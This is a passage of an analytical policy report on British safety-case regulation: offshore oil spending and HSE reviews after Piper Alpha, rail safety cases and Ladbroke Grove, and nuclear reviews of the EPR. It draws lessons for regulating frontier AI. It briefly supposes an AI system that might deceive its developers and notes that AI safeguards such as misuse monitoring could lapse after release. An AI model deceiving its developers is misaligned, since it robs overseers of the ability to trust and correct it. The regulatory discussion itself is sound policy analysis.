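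The workers' answers are hard to interpret. Of those who responded, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than one in five thought HSE wrote it.

### Where the money went

The 19 companies reported £971.0 million of spending for 1992 to 1995. Since the survey took place early in 1995, much of the £309.0 million for that year was only planned.

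| Spending, 1992 to 1995 | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical changes** | **779.6** | **80%** |
| Temporary refuges | 201.7 | 21% |
| Moving or separating living quarters | 120.5 | 12% |
| Shutdown and isolation valves | 77.5 | 8% |
| Gas detection | 69.7 | 7% |
| Other physical changes | 310.2 | 32% |
| **Preparing safety cases** | **134.5** | **14%** |
| **Internal management and training** | **56.7** | **6%** |
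| **Total** (including £0.3 million of other costs) | **971.0** | **100%** |

A temporary refuge is a protected space where the crew can shelter from fire and smoke until they can escape. The companies spent more on refuges alone than on preparing all their safety cases, and they spent £5.80 on physical changes for every £1 on preparation. These figures count against the view that a proof-of-safety rule would produce mainly documents.

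The figures leave out some of the cost of paperwork. Only six oil companies counted their senior managers' time, and the Aberdeen researchers thought the missing time cost about £100 million across the whole industry. Adding that full amount to the 19 companies' preparation costs would raise the share for preparation from 14% to 22%. That is too high, because some of the missing time belongs to other companies and some was spent on managing safety.

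Part of the preparation money paid for quantified risk assessment, which uses estimated failure rates to calculate the yearly chance of death or a major accident. Some managers said these calculations revealed risks they had not known about and helped them decide what to fix first, so that part of the money was safety investment, not persuasion spending. Others doubted the overall totals or found that the results conflicted with their own engineering judgement. The cost figures do not separate the analysis from the writing.

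Spending is also a poor guide to which changes mattered. Most of the managers who discussed the improvements since Piper Alpha thought the important ones were in attitudes, procedures and management systems rather than equipment. These cost little, with the companies reporting only £27.5 million for better safety management systems and £9.9 million for extra training.

### How much of the spending the safety case caused

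A prescriptive rule had already led companies to spend heavily. Regulations of 1989 required emergency shutdown valves, which cut off the flow from a pipeline to a burning platform. The same 19 companies spent £465.4 million on these valves between 1988 and 1992, including £294.2 million in 1990. Their total spending in response to Piper Alpha was higher in 1990, before the safety case regulations existed, than in any later year.

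The valve rule covered one type of equipment, yet it produced about 60% as much physical investment as the whole safety case programme, and did so faster. This counts against the view that companies spend on safety only when they have to prove it. The valve rule worked because everyone knew after Piper Alpha that the valves were needed, but it gave companies no reason to look for other hazards. The later safety case spending addressed a range of hazards that differed between installations. That spending is the more relevant precedent for AI, because nobody can yet write an equivalent of the valve rule for a system that might deceive its developers.

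It is uncertain how much of that later spending would have happened anyway. Companies told the researchers that they could not easily separate the cost of the safety case from the cost of Cullen's other recommendations, their own reforms or normal business. HSE's evaluation has the same difficulty. The Aberdeen researchers attribute the nearly £1 billion to Cullen's recommendations and the regulations together in one passage, and about the same sum to the safety case alone in another.

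Scaled up to the whole industry, their estimate was that companies spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion responding to Piper Alpha up to 1995, including £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the safety case. That is roughly £5 million to £6 million per installation. The industry's trade association put the cost of the new regulations at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995). HSE's own forecast had been £1.2 billion to £2 billion. The association had a reason to overstate the cost, and HSE had a reason to understate it.

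The interviews are not much help with causes either. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. But the report had recommended safety cases two years before they became law, so a company that acted on it in 1991 may have been preparing for the rule.

The companies probably did not spend this money to increase profits. Between 1988 and 1995 they identified less than £20 million of financial savings from this work, which had cost about £1.8 billion. They expected more savings later, and avoiding a single disaster would be worth a great deal, but they seem unlikely to have spent this much in an ordinary year just to be more efficient. Either the law or fear of another Piper Alpha drove the spending. If a rule for frontier AI came before any comparable disaster, only the law would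 drive developers' spending.

There is one sign that the safety case led operators to do more than the minimum. Of the 16 oil and gas operators, 15 said the regulations had benefited their operations overseas, where British law did not apply. Three large companies said they had adopted the safety case approach worldwide, and others used its main elements in less detail. The researchers could not put a value on these overseas benefits. Some managers added that how much of the approach they could apply abroad depended on local laws and economic conditions, because their competitors there did not bear the same costs.

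### What the reviewers changed

When an HSE reviewer had a serious concern about a safety case, HSE sent the company a written objection. HSE could not accept a case with an unresolved top-level objection, and might not accept one with an unresolved second-level objection. By the end of March 1995, HSE had issued 13 top-level and 575 second-level objections, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them.

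Most objections did not change anything on the installation. HSE reviewed responses in a limited sample of cases and found that about 10% of objections led to tangible safety improvements. In response to the rest, companies either clarified their argument (45%) or supplied more information (45%). If the sample was typical, about 60 of the 588 objections led to improvements.

Some of these changes were substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE raised concerns that the whole mooring system could fail. A drilling rig got extra heat protection along the route to its lifeboats. On another platform, the company brought forward safety upgrades by up to a year. The major changes that HSE listed cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

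HSE argued that its indirect influence may have been at least as great as this, because companies that expected a thorough review fixed problems before submitting anything. The models in the previous section would predict this behavior. However, the objections cannot be used to check HSE's claim, because problems that companies fixed in advance drew no objections.

In December 1995, Oil & Gas Journal reported that HSE had required 22 major engineering changes and 694 lesser ones. Those numbers look very much like updated totals for the two levels of objection, and an HSE official divided them among engineering, hazard assessment and management in nearly the same proportions. If they are updated totals, most of the 716 "changes" were probably clarifications and extra information too.

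HSE never refused a safety case in this period. Baily (1996), an HSE inspector who had helped to run the reviews, reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline. It accepted many of them based on promises of major improvements later. HSE came closest to a refusal with a drilling rig whose owner had not shown that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

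A record of no refusals could mean that the threat of refusal was credible enough to make every company comply, or that HSE was never going to refuse. The timetable gives some reason to suspect the second. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by the end of March 1995 but had finished 92 and accepted 89. It then accepted the other 136 in eight months, at about three times the earlier monthly rate. Many of those reviews must have been well advanced by March, but HSE had to decide every case by the same date, and each refusal would have shut down an installation.

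When a regulator accepts a safety case on a promise, the proof comes later, after the company already has its permission. Baily saw that offshore practice could easily drift from what the company had promised. Onshore project teams and outside consultants had written most of the safety cases, the consultants left once HSE had accepted them, and workers often found the documents hard to relate to their jobs. By August 1996, during an industry drive to cut costs, operators were reconsidering some measures that had earlier seemed worthwhile and proposing alternatives.

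### The claim that risk fell by 70%

HSE estimated that the safety case programme could cut the risk of death by about 70%, based on 13 installations that employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. Of the safety cases it had assessed, only these 13 contained enough data to compare the risk before and after the planned work. HSE multiplied the individual risk on each installation by the number of people exposed, and got four expected deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it.

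Three platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of the reduction, and they were also undergoing major modifications for commercial reasons. HSE's published risk table implies that expected deaths on the other ten installations fell by about 55%. The installation with the highest individual risk did not improve, although it was normally unmanned and its risk was calculated as if someone were always there.

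The larger weakness is that these reductions are predictions, not observations. The operators and their contractors calculated the existing risk and the risk that would remain once the work was finished. HSE points out that errors tend to cancel when the same method produces both numbers, but this applies only to errors that affect both equally, such as a failure rate that is too high throughout. The errors don't cancel if a company overestimates how well its new equipment will work, which a company seeking approval has an incentive to do.

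HSE called the result a "potential" reduction and said that some of it was probably due to other causes. But a year later Baily wrote that the evaluation had estimated a reduction of about 70% in average individual risk "through the safety case regime". The trade association said that the risk of a major disaster had fallen by 90%. It also cited a 44% fall in the frequency of injuries between 1988–89 and 1993–94, but most of that period came before companies had to submit a safety case.

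### Gas and oil leaks from 1995 to 2011

Leaks are a better test than calculated risks because they are real events and there are enough of them to count. A leak of oil or gas can lead to a fire or explosion, as it did on Piper Alpha. Companies reported 4,294 leaks in British waters between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major.

Acheampong and colleagues studied the releases from 1995 to 2011. They grouped installations by type, age, region and water depth, and counted each group's releases each year, adjusting for the number of installations in the group. Releases fell by 3.2% a year in their simpler statistical model and by 3.6% a year in a second model that handles very uneven counts better. Either rate adds up to a fall of a little over 40% across the period. The paper also gives a figure of 21% for the whole period, but this seems to come from reading an average change of 0.21 releases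 as a percentage.

The trend is less certain than it looks. When Acheampong and colleagues add the oil price to the two models, the yearly decline becomes 0.8% in one and 5.1% in the other, and neither figure is statistically significant. The decline may still be real, because the oil price rose over much of the same period, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of passing time.

Leaks hardly became rarer in the first nine years after the safety case became compulsory. From 1996 to 2004, the estimated yearly rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level. It then dropped, and between 2008 and 2010 it was about 40% lower than in 1995. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is probably a fault in the data.

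One explanation is that the safety case did little to prevent leaks and something else reduced them after 2004. HSE ran a large inspection campaign in those years and revised the regulations in 2006 to free more staff for inspections. Another explanation is that companies made their biggest improvements between 1990 and 1995, before the study's data begin, in which case the study would miss most of the effect.

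The data cannot isolate the effect of the 1992 regulations. That would require comparable counts from before they came in, or from a similar offshore industry that never adopted them, and Acheampong and colleagues have neither. They also lack data on how HSE chose its inspections and on what operators spent on maintenance, which is confidential. Steadily improving technology or a growing reluctance to report small leaks would produce the same downward trend in the counts as a successful law. The paper nevertheless concludes that the decline reflects the commitment of the companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case.

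HSE had the same difficulty when it paid for a study of one part of the system, a 1996 amendment that required operators to have an independent expert verify safety-critical equipment. The researchers tried to compare verification with the certificates it replaced. According to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, they found too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from everything else that had changed, so they relied on interviews instead.

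### Steinzor's case against the system

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. The American presidential commission on the disaster recommended an approach similar to Britain's North Sea safety case. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, Rena Steinzor (2011) sharply criticised the British system and argued that the United States should not adopt such an approach. Steinzor, a law professor, was also president of the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours strong regulation.

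One of Steinzor's main objections to safety cases is their secrecy. American pollution permits are public, but almost nobody outside the company and HSE may read a full safety case, which runs to between 390 and 610 pages for a medium-sized production platform. Workers' representatives may do so only in limited circumstances. Academics and campaigners therefore cannot check whether the argument is sound or whether HSE was right to accept it.

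Steinzor also thinks the British standard is too lax. HSE's guidance sets the maximum risk for an offshore worker at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and values a life at £1 million (about $1.6 million) when companies weigh the cost of a precaution. The American environmental regulator had recently used $8.8 million. But Steinzor notes that the British calculation generally multiplies the value of a life by six before a cost counts as disproportionate, which would bring it to about $9.5 million, slightly above the American figure. The ALARP duty also still applies to risks below the 1 in 1,000 limit.

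Of the 13 installations behind the 70% estimate, seven started with a calculated risk above the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and six of those finished below it. The ceiling may have forced real improvements to the platforms, led analysts to adjust their calculations to meet it, or both.

The most damaging evidence in Steinzor's article comes from a 2007 report in which HSE described its inspections of 100 offshore installations and judged the state of the plant to be poor on more than half of them. Temporary refuges had been the largest named item of spending from 1992 to 1995. A refuge protects people only if its ventilation system can shut out smoke and gas, and 64% of these systems failed HSE's tests to some degree. HSE also found that operators relied too much on theoretical risk assessments to justify running with degraded equipment.

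This suggests that requiring approval is better at getting companies to build safeguards than to maintain them. Companies had a strong reason to install a refuge while HSE was deciding whether they could operate. Ten years later, no decision about them, or about the smaller firms that had since bought their platforms, depended on whether the ventilation still worked. HSE blamed the decline partly on the low oil prices of the 1990s, when the industry cut maintenance jobs. The same could happen to any AI safeguard that needs continuing work after release, such as monitoring for misuse.

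Steinzor's comparison of injuries is less convincing. A drilling trade association collected voluntary, unaudited figures for 2007 to 2009, covering about 110 million working hours each in American and European waters. Injuries that kept someone off work were about 70% more frequent per hour in Europe, but the rate of all recorded injuries was about 17% lower there, and one person died in European waters compared with five in American waters. The European figures include countries other than Britain, there were too few deaths to compare, and the rate of slips and falls is a poor guide to the chance of an explosion, as Steinzor acknowledges.

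Steinzor also asks why BP, which had long experience with the North Sea system, failed so badly in the Gulf of Mexico. One company's failure does not refute the 15 of 16 operators that reported benefits to their operations overseas, but it shows that such reports, even sincere ones, guarantee little.

### Replies to Steinzor

Part of Steinzor's argument is that regulators have too few staff, and defenders of safety cases largely agree. The American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, and Steinzor expected that number to stay far too low to review hundreds of long technical arguments. In Britain, too, the campaigning magazine Hazards described HSE's offshore division as tiny and shrinking. Cullen had concluded that inspectors who visited Piper Alpha weeks before the explosion missed obvious faults, partly because the Department of Energy had too few inspectors.

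*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins 2012) defends safety cases but argues that they have worked only where the regulator is competent, independent and well funded. Without such a regulator, review becomes a formality. Hopkins cites a British military aircraft whose safety case missed the hazards that led to its crash. Inspectors also have to visit installations to check that the promised controls work, so the regulator must hire people who can argue with a company's own experts and pay them accordingly. On this view, the neglected refuges were a result of weak checking.

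The two disagree more deeply about how much discretion safety cases give companies. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Deepwater Horizon spill commission waivers on self regulation*, objected that safety cases amount to letting managers decide for themselves, one facility at a time. Hopkins replies that a safety case must name the standards the company will follow, which the regulator can then enforce. The regulator can reject a weak standard because the ALARP duty requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Hopkins credits this duty with the higher standard of fire protection on rigs in British waters, although the source for that comparison is an informal paper by a former auditor at Shell.

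Prescriptive rules can also lead companies to spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on safety. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the American workplace regulator proposed $87 million in further fines because the company had not made all the required improvements. In one part of the dispute, over the refinery's relief valves, BP's lawyers argued that the relevant industry standard was only a "recommended practice", so the company did not have to apply it to existing valves. Hopkins argues that this kind of technicality would not have helped BP under a general duty to reduce risk.

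The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. British companies must consult elected safety representatives while preparing a safety case, which gives people outside management some chance to find mistakes. But in the 1995 survey, 19% of those representatives seemed unaware of this right. Burden reversal doesn't require secrecy, and an AI regulator could publish most of a safety case while withholding the parts that would help an attacker or a competitor.

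### Later changes to the rules

Judging by its reforms, HSE had been spending too much time reviewing documents. Under the 1992 rules, an operator might have to submit about 16 safety cases and revisions for a production platform over 25 years. New regulations in 2005 cut this to about six by replacing resubmission every three years with a single safety case for the life of the installation. HSE aimed to move staff from assessing safety cases to inspecting installations, which it expected would do more for safety.

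HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) concludes that the change succeeded. It reports the reduction in submissions but does not measure any effect on accidents. By 2020 the 2005 regulations covered only inland waters such as estuaries, where no company was operating, so HSE chose to keep its review brief.

European law led to another revision in 2015. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020) relies on surveys, workshops and interviews with companies, workers' representatives and HSE inspectors. In the survey, 95% of industry respondents, 86% of workers' representatives and 93% of inspectors agreed that the system was the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. Such broad support is some evidence that the system works, particularly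 since companies pay for it and might be expected to complain. But everyone in the survey worked within the system, and most had little reason to know how well an alternative would have done.

The same review gives an example of spending that did little to make workers safer. Moving 320 installations to the 2015 rules cost companies about £43 million, or roughly £130,000 per installation. The people HSE consulted welcomed the closer attention to environmental risks, but did not think the new rules had made workers any safer than the old ones. They also complained that safety cases were getting longer and more repetitive, and were now so large and complex that they were losing their effectiveness and were no use for sharing with the workforce.

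## Rail and nuclear power: regulatory histories

Britain extended the safety case from the North Sea to its railways in 1994. The government was breaking up British Rail, the state railway. One company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, and separate companies ran the trains. Under the new rules, Railtrack could not let trains use its network until HSE had accepted its safety case. Every train operator also had to write a safety case, but sent it to Railtrack for review instead of to HSE. Companies already running trains on 28 February 1994 had two years to win acceptance.

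### Railtrack as reviewer

Railtrack was therefore judging its own customers, and refusing a train operator would have lost it the fees that operator paid to use the track. It also had reasons to be strict: a crash could wreck its property and reputation, and the operators would pay for any extra precautions it demanded. Neither incentive would lead a reviewer to weigh the public's risk fairly against the operator's cost. The legal test was also narrower than whether an operator was safe. Railtrack only had to be satisfied that the operator's procedures would allow Railtrack to meet its own safety duties.

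On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside London's Paddington station, and hit a high-speed train almost head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to ORR, today's rail regulator. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this crash. According to Railway Gazette's report on his findings, the root cause was an unsafe layout of track and signals that British Rail had installed between 1989 and 1992. Cullen also criticised the training that Thames Trains had given the driver, who had been recruited only that February.

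Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years, and Cullen found that Railtrack had not dealt with the problem. At the time, Thames Trains had a safety case approved by Railtrack, and Railtrack had one approved by HSE, so Railtrack's conflict of interest cannot explain everything that went wrong. HSE's railway inspectors had also trusted the companies too much.

New regulations in 2000 moved the decision on operators' safety cases to HSE. The company in charge of the track could still recommend a decision, and HSE had to give reasons if it disagreed. Cullen's second report, in September 2001, supported HSE's new role and recommended that Railtrack also stop setting industry safety standards. The same conflict could arise with frontier AI, because under the FRONTIER Act each developer would hire its own verifier, and a verifier that was hard to please could lose the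 contract.

Soon afterwards, ORR's *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (2006) replaced rail safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorisations for the companies in charge of the track. The regulations took effect in stages from April to October 2006. One reason for the change was a European directive on rail safety, and ORR also describes the change as a chance to consolidate several overlapping sets of rules. Companies still needed permission before they could operate, and still had to supply enough evidence to get it, but the evidence now concerned their system for managing safety. The end of rail safety cases is therefore not evidence that Britain gave up on requiring proof, because the railways kept burden reversal.

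### Train protection and the argument from cost

Equipment that could have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash already existed. Automatic train protection tracks a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop at the next red signal. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash had recommended it for the national network, and British Rail had tried it on two routes, including the main line out of Paddington.

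The law required companies to install automatic train protection only if doing so was reasonably practicable. In the mid-1990s the industry calculated that equipping the whole network would cost several times more per death prevented than the value it placed on a life. The government accepted in 1995 that this was too much. In 1998 Thames Trains decided not to fit the system to its own trains.

A company can therefore meet the burden of proof without making anything safer. It has to show that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it can do that by showing that the next improvement is not worth its cost. This can be legitimate, because if the calculation was right, the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. One terrible crash does not refute an estimate that allowed for some crashes. But the rule did not require the companies to spend the money on safety elsewhere.

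The government then chose a prescriptive rule. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999, made two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, required a basic form of train protection across the network by the end of 2003. The industry met this requirement with a system that uses devices on the track near selected signals to brake a train that passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. This system is cheaper than full protection but less effective when trains are moving very quickly. The regulations still required full protection, which continuously controls a train's speed, where that was reasonably practicable. Companies could therefore still avoid installing full protection because of its cost, but could no longer avoid the basic system for that reason.

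Later official figures are weak evidence of how much equipment was installed because of the inquiries. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) counts 200 recommendations from three public inquiries, 28 of them on train protection, and reports that all were "closed or addressed". But a regulator can close a recommendation after deciding that no further action is worthwhile.

Frontier AI developers could exaggerate the case that a safeguard costs too much far more easily than train companies could, because train companies had decades of accidents from which to estimate the benefit of better brakes. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million a year and guards against a catastrophe that would do £10 billion of damage. If it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 100, it prevents £100 million of expected damage a year and is clearly worth buying. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, it prevents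 only £1 million, and the developer could reject it even under a rule that required spending up to ten times the benefit. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is closer, and the developer would make the initial estimate.

### Permission to build a reactor

Britain required permission for nuclear sites long before it required safety cases offshore or on the railways. Under a 1965 law, a company needs a site licence before it can build or run a nuclear installation. HSE's nuclear branch issued the licences until 2011, when it became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), first as an agency of HSE and later as an independent body. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes how the system works. ONR checks that the applicant has the technical skill and organisation to run the plant, and that the site is suitable. The licence carries 36 conditions. The company must also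 produce a safety case before each main stage, such as construction or operation, and revise it whenever the plant changes significantly.

The companies that ONR regulates pay about 95% of its costs. This is less of a problem than Railtrack's position was, because ONR can bill only what it spends and operators cannot switch to a rival regulator, so ONR gains nothing by granting approval. If anything, the arrangement makes it cheap for ONR to ask another question, since the company pays both to answer it and to have ONR review the answer. Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts too much research in this situation, where a regulator can always ask for more evidence at the company's expense.

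ONR's inspectors judge safety cases with the help of its Safety Assessment Principles, which include nine numerical targets. Each target has two levels. A new plant should at least meet the upper one, the Basic Safety Level. Once a plant reaches the lower one, the Basic Safety Objective, ONR no longer considers further scrutiny a good use of its time. The company is still legally required to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

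The objective for people living near a plant is 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. It is the yearly risk of death that British guidance treats as broadly acceptable, one in a million, divided by the 5% chance of fatal cancer from each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) under the standard model of radiation risk. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

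The two levels also affect how much a company must spend. In practice, a company whose plant is at the upper level may refuse a precaution only if it costs at least ten times as much as the benefit, while one whose plant is at the objective may refuse any precaution that costs more than the benefit. A company would have to take a £30 million precaution that prevents £10 million of expected harm if its plant were at the upper level, but not if it were at the objective. If the company successfully argues that its estimated risk should be lowered from the upper level to the objective, it saves the £30 million without changing the plant.

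### The EPR's control systems

A reactor designer can seek approval for a design before anyone has chosen a site. This review, the Generic Design Assessment, is voluntary, but it lets buyers find out early whether the regulators are likely to object. Two French companies, EDF and Areva, submitted the EPR, a large reactor that EDF later chose for Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

The main dispute was over the electronics that run the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. HSE told the companies in a letter of 16 April 2009, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*, that it was formally questioning whether their arrangement was adequate. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE had four major concerns, the first of which was the complexity of the connections between systems.

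*Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which the French regulator ASN published that November with its British and Finnish counterparts, said that all three had raised broadly similar issues. They were concerned that the systems that ran the reactor in normal conditions were too closely connected to the ones that would take over in an emergency. In a passage that Energy Daily quotes, the regulators explained that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it.

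Areva replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. That reply was inadequate because the companies had to show that the systems were independent. It would have been a good defence under a rule that required the state to prove danger.

The companies changed the design by adding a "non-computerised safety system", which is recorded in a revision of EDF Energy's *PCSR*, its pre-construction safety report, dated 27 March 2011. The backup used analogue electronics, so a software fault that disabled the computers would not disable it. HSE closed its formal objection to the control systems, but the wider design review continued. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment*, which covers the remaining issues, is dated 13 December 2012, three years and eight months after the letter.

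EDF modelled Hinkley Point C on its Flamanville plant, where the French regulator accepted two control systems as different enough from each other. Fingleton reports that the third system at Hinkley needed 76 more equipment cabinets for each of its two reactors and control panels twice the size. This equipment, together with a stricter British classification of the air conditioning that cools it, added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems. The third system took more than a decade to design, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the project's cost.

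This is the kind of safety investment that supporters of burden reversal hope for, because the companies paid for equipment that removed a way for the reactor to fail. It is harder to tell whether the backup was good value, since Fingleton gives its cost but does not estimate how much it reduced the risk of an accident. The French regulator accepted two systems, which suggests that the third was not obviously necessary but does not prove it was useless.

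The review also seems to have led the companies to look for problems themselves. In a later report on how the design copes with faults, an ONR inspector described further changes to the control systems, including a new trip signal for high pressure in one of the reactor's main pipes. The inspector wrote that the companies had "proactively identified" these changes and that the changes would significantly improve safety. HSE claimed a similar indirect influence offshore, but here the inspector could point to particular changes. We cannot know whether EDF and Areva would have made them without the review.

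Timing probably helped. World Nuclear News noted that changes were more difficult in Finland and France, where EPRs were already at an advanced stage of construction, while Britain required the studies to be complete before construction began. This is a reason to review an AI system before its developer has spent months training it. But many of a model's dangerous abilities become apparent only after training, whereas engineers can find a bad connection in a drawing.

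### The case against too much proof

In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. The taskforce reported in November that Britain had become "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects", and that regulation was central to the decline. Fingleton thinks the British system makes companies do too much, which is nearly the opposite of Steinzor's complaint that it let them do too little.

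Some of the excess is paperwork, as the approvals for a nuclear project often require tens of thousands of pages. Safety cases have become so long and technical that readers cannot find what matters, so the documents may no longer serve their purpose. Operators and regulators both hire consultants to cope, and the taskforce believes this has sustained an industry that benefits from complexity. Relying on consultants also means that the regulator's own staff examine less of the evidence. More spending on documents can therefore lower the detection rate even if nobody intends to mislead.

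Other money goes into equipment that achieves very little. During the British review of another reactor, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the designers added fine air filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton describes this as an expensive change that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The filters count as safety investment because they lowered the risk slightly, but their main value to the designers was probably that they made approval easier. This is a reason for caution about the offshore figures, in which 80% of the reported spending went on physical changes, because a company can buy equipment without becoming much safer.

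Inspectors can also ask for changes that make no sense for the design they are reviewing. The same reactor had its spent fuel pool high in the building, as reactors of its type normally do. Some inspectors objected, citing a limit at Sizewell B, a British plant of a different type, where operators may lift fuel containers no more than 30 centimetres. One proposed alternative, a ramp, would have required a structure 230 metres long. According to the taskforce, some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the designer had spent a great deal of time and money defending it.

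These examples do not show how common such waste is. The taskforce chose not to cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to encourage people to speak openly, so outsiders cannot check that evidence. Many of the people it consulted work for companies that pay for regulation. The taskforce also acknowledges that nuclear projects run late and over budget in other countries, including some with different rules, so regulation can only partly explain Britain's costs.

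The taskforce blames the industry as well as regulators. Much of the industry has little competition and can pass its costs on to customers or taxpayers, so managers often find it easier to buy an extra safeguard than to argue that it is unnecessary. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by persuading its regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building.

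Frontier AI companies compete harder than nuclear operators and lose more from delay, so they would probably challenge a regulator much more often. Those challenges should lead to fewer pointless filters, but they would also put more pressure on the reviewer to accept weak arguments.

### Why one standard produced opposite complaints

The same legal standard let train companies refuse a system that would have saved lives and led reactor designers to install filters that did almost nothing. One reason is probably that the two industries argued differently about cost. The railways calculated how much train protection would cost for each death it prevented, and the figure was too high. Nuclear companies calculate risks in detail but rarely set them against costs, and Fingleton reports that a large majority of their arguments about what is reasonably practicable rely on qualitative judgement.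 It is hard to show that a precaution is too expensive without a number for its benefit.

The taskforce therefore wants more cost-benefit analysis. That should reduce waste where costs and benefits are reasonably well known, as with the air filters. It would help less with rare disasters, where the result depends mostly on an uncertain probability. It would also give companies more reason to hire people who are good at producing low estimates of that probability.

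Standards have risen as well. HSE's nuclear branch, which later became ONR, lowered some of the radiation objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the harm from radiation had not changed much. The taskforce says that features of the latest plant design can likewise become the expected practice for the next. The defence of this approach is that a lower dose must be practicable if plants have already operated at it. But a company that expects any improvement to become compulsory may hesitate to make it.

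In AI, the effect could either reduce or increase investment in safety. A developer might avoid an expensive safeguard for fear of having to keep it permanently. But a developer that already had a good one might want the regulator to require it of everyone, since rivals would then have to spend money catching up.

Defenders of the existing objectives reply that these are not binding and only guide inspectors on when to stop. Fingleton answers that companies and inspectors treat them as targets anyway. The taskforce also quotes ONR's description of them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", which makes them sound like more than a stopping point.

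### Approved designs are hard to change

A company that has proved one design safe has a reason not to improve it. The approval applies to the design the regulator reviewed, so a significant change means revising the safety case and perhaps waiting for another decision. An improvement then has to be worth the cost of making it, of proving the design safe again and of any delay.

The EPR review shows how much administration this can involve. The Environment Agency's *GDA Final Assessment Report UK EPR-01* required EDF and Areva to control every change to their submission that resulted from a design change, until the regulators gave their final acceptance. Keeping the documents up to date was a formal issue with three actions, and ONR wrote a report on whether the companies had completed them. Without such controls, a regulator may lose track of the changes and approve an outdated design that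 will not be built.

Companies sometimes avoid changes without asking the regulator. One nuclear company told the taskforce that it had decided against modular manufacturing, in which factories build large sections of a plant and deliver them to the site. The method could have saved a lot of time and money, but the company thought that changing an existing design was risky and that the regulator would not like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, but it suggests that some of the reluctance to change designs comes from companies' expectations rather than the rules themselves, so some of it may be easy to fix.

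Freezing a design also has advantages. Builders make fewer mistakes when they repeat the same plant, and regulators don't have to start each review from scratch. Fingleton wants Britain to build reactors in fleets for this reason, and to rely much more on reviews by trusted foreign regulators. So the taskforce's two complaints are in tension. It says British reviewers force too many changes on designs that other countries have approved, as with the EPR's backup, but also that the system discourages companies from making changes they want.

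Freezing approved designs would probably do more harm in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months and adjust its safeguards even more often. If a company finds a better way to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, and approval of the new version takes three months, the public gets the worse, already approved version until then. A regulator could let developers make small safety fixes without asking first, but someone would have to decide what counts as small, and a fix for one problem can cause another.

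### What the government did in 2026

The government published its response on 13 March 2026. It accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (Minhinick, *Building our nuclear nation*, 2026). In a letter sent the same day, the government promised to carry out the planned measures by December 2027 (UK Government, *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*, 2026). Three days later the energy minister told Parliament that the government agreed with the taskforce that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", and said that the government would maintain high safety standards (Shanks, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

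ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, welcomed the government's plan in *Taskforce update* (2026) and called ONR an "enabling regulator". ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives from nuclear sites had committed to simplifying their safety cases. Regulators and government were to agree the direction of a wider "Proportionality Action Plan" that summer and have the new methods fully in use by mid-2027. A regulator's support for its own government's policy is weak evidence that the taskforce was right about the costs, but it suggests that ONR sees room to cut paperwork without giving up much safety.

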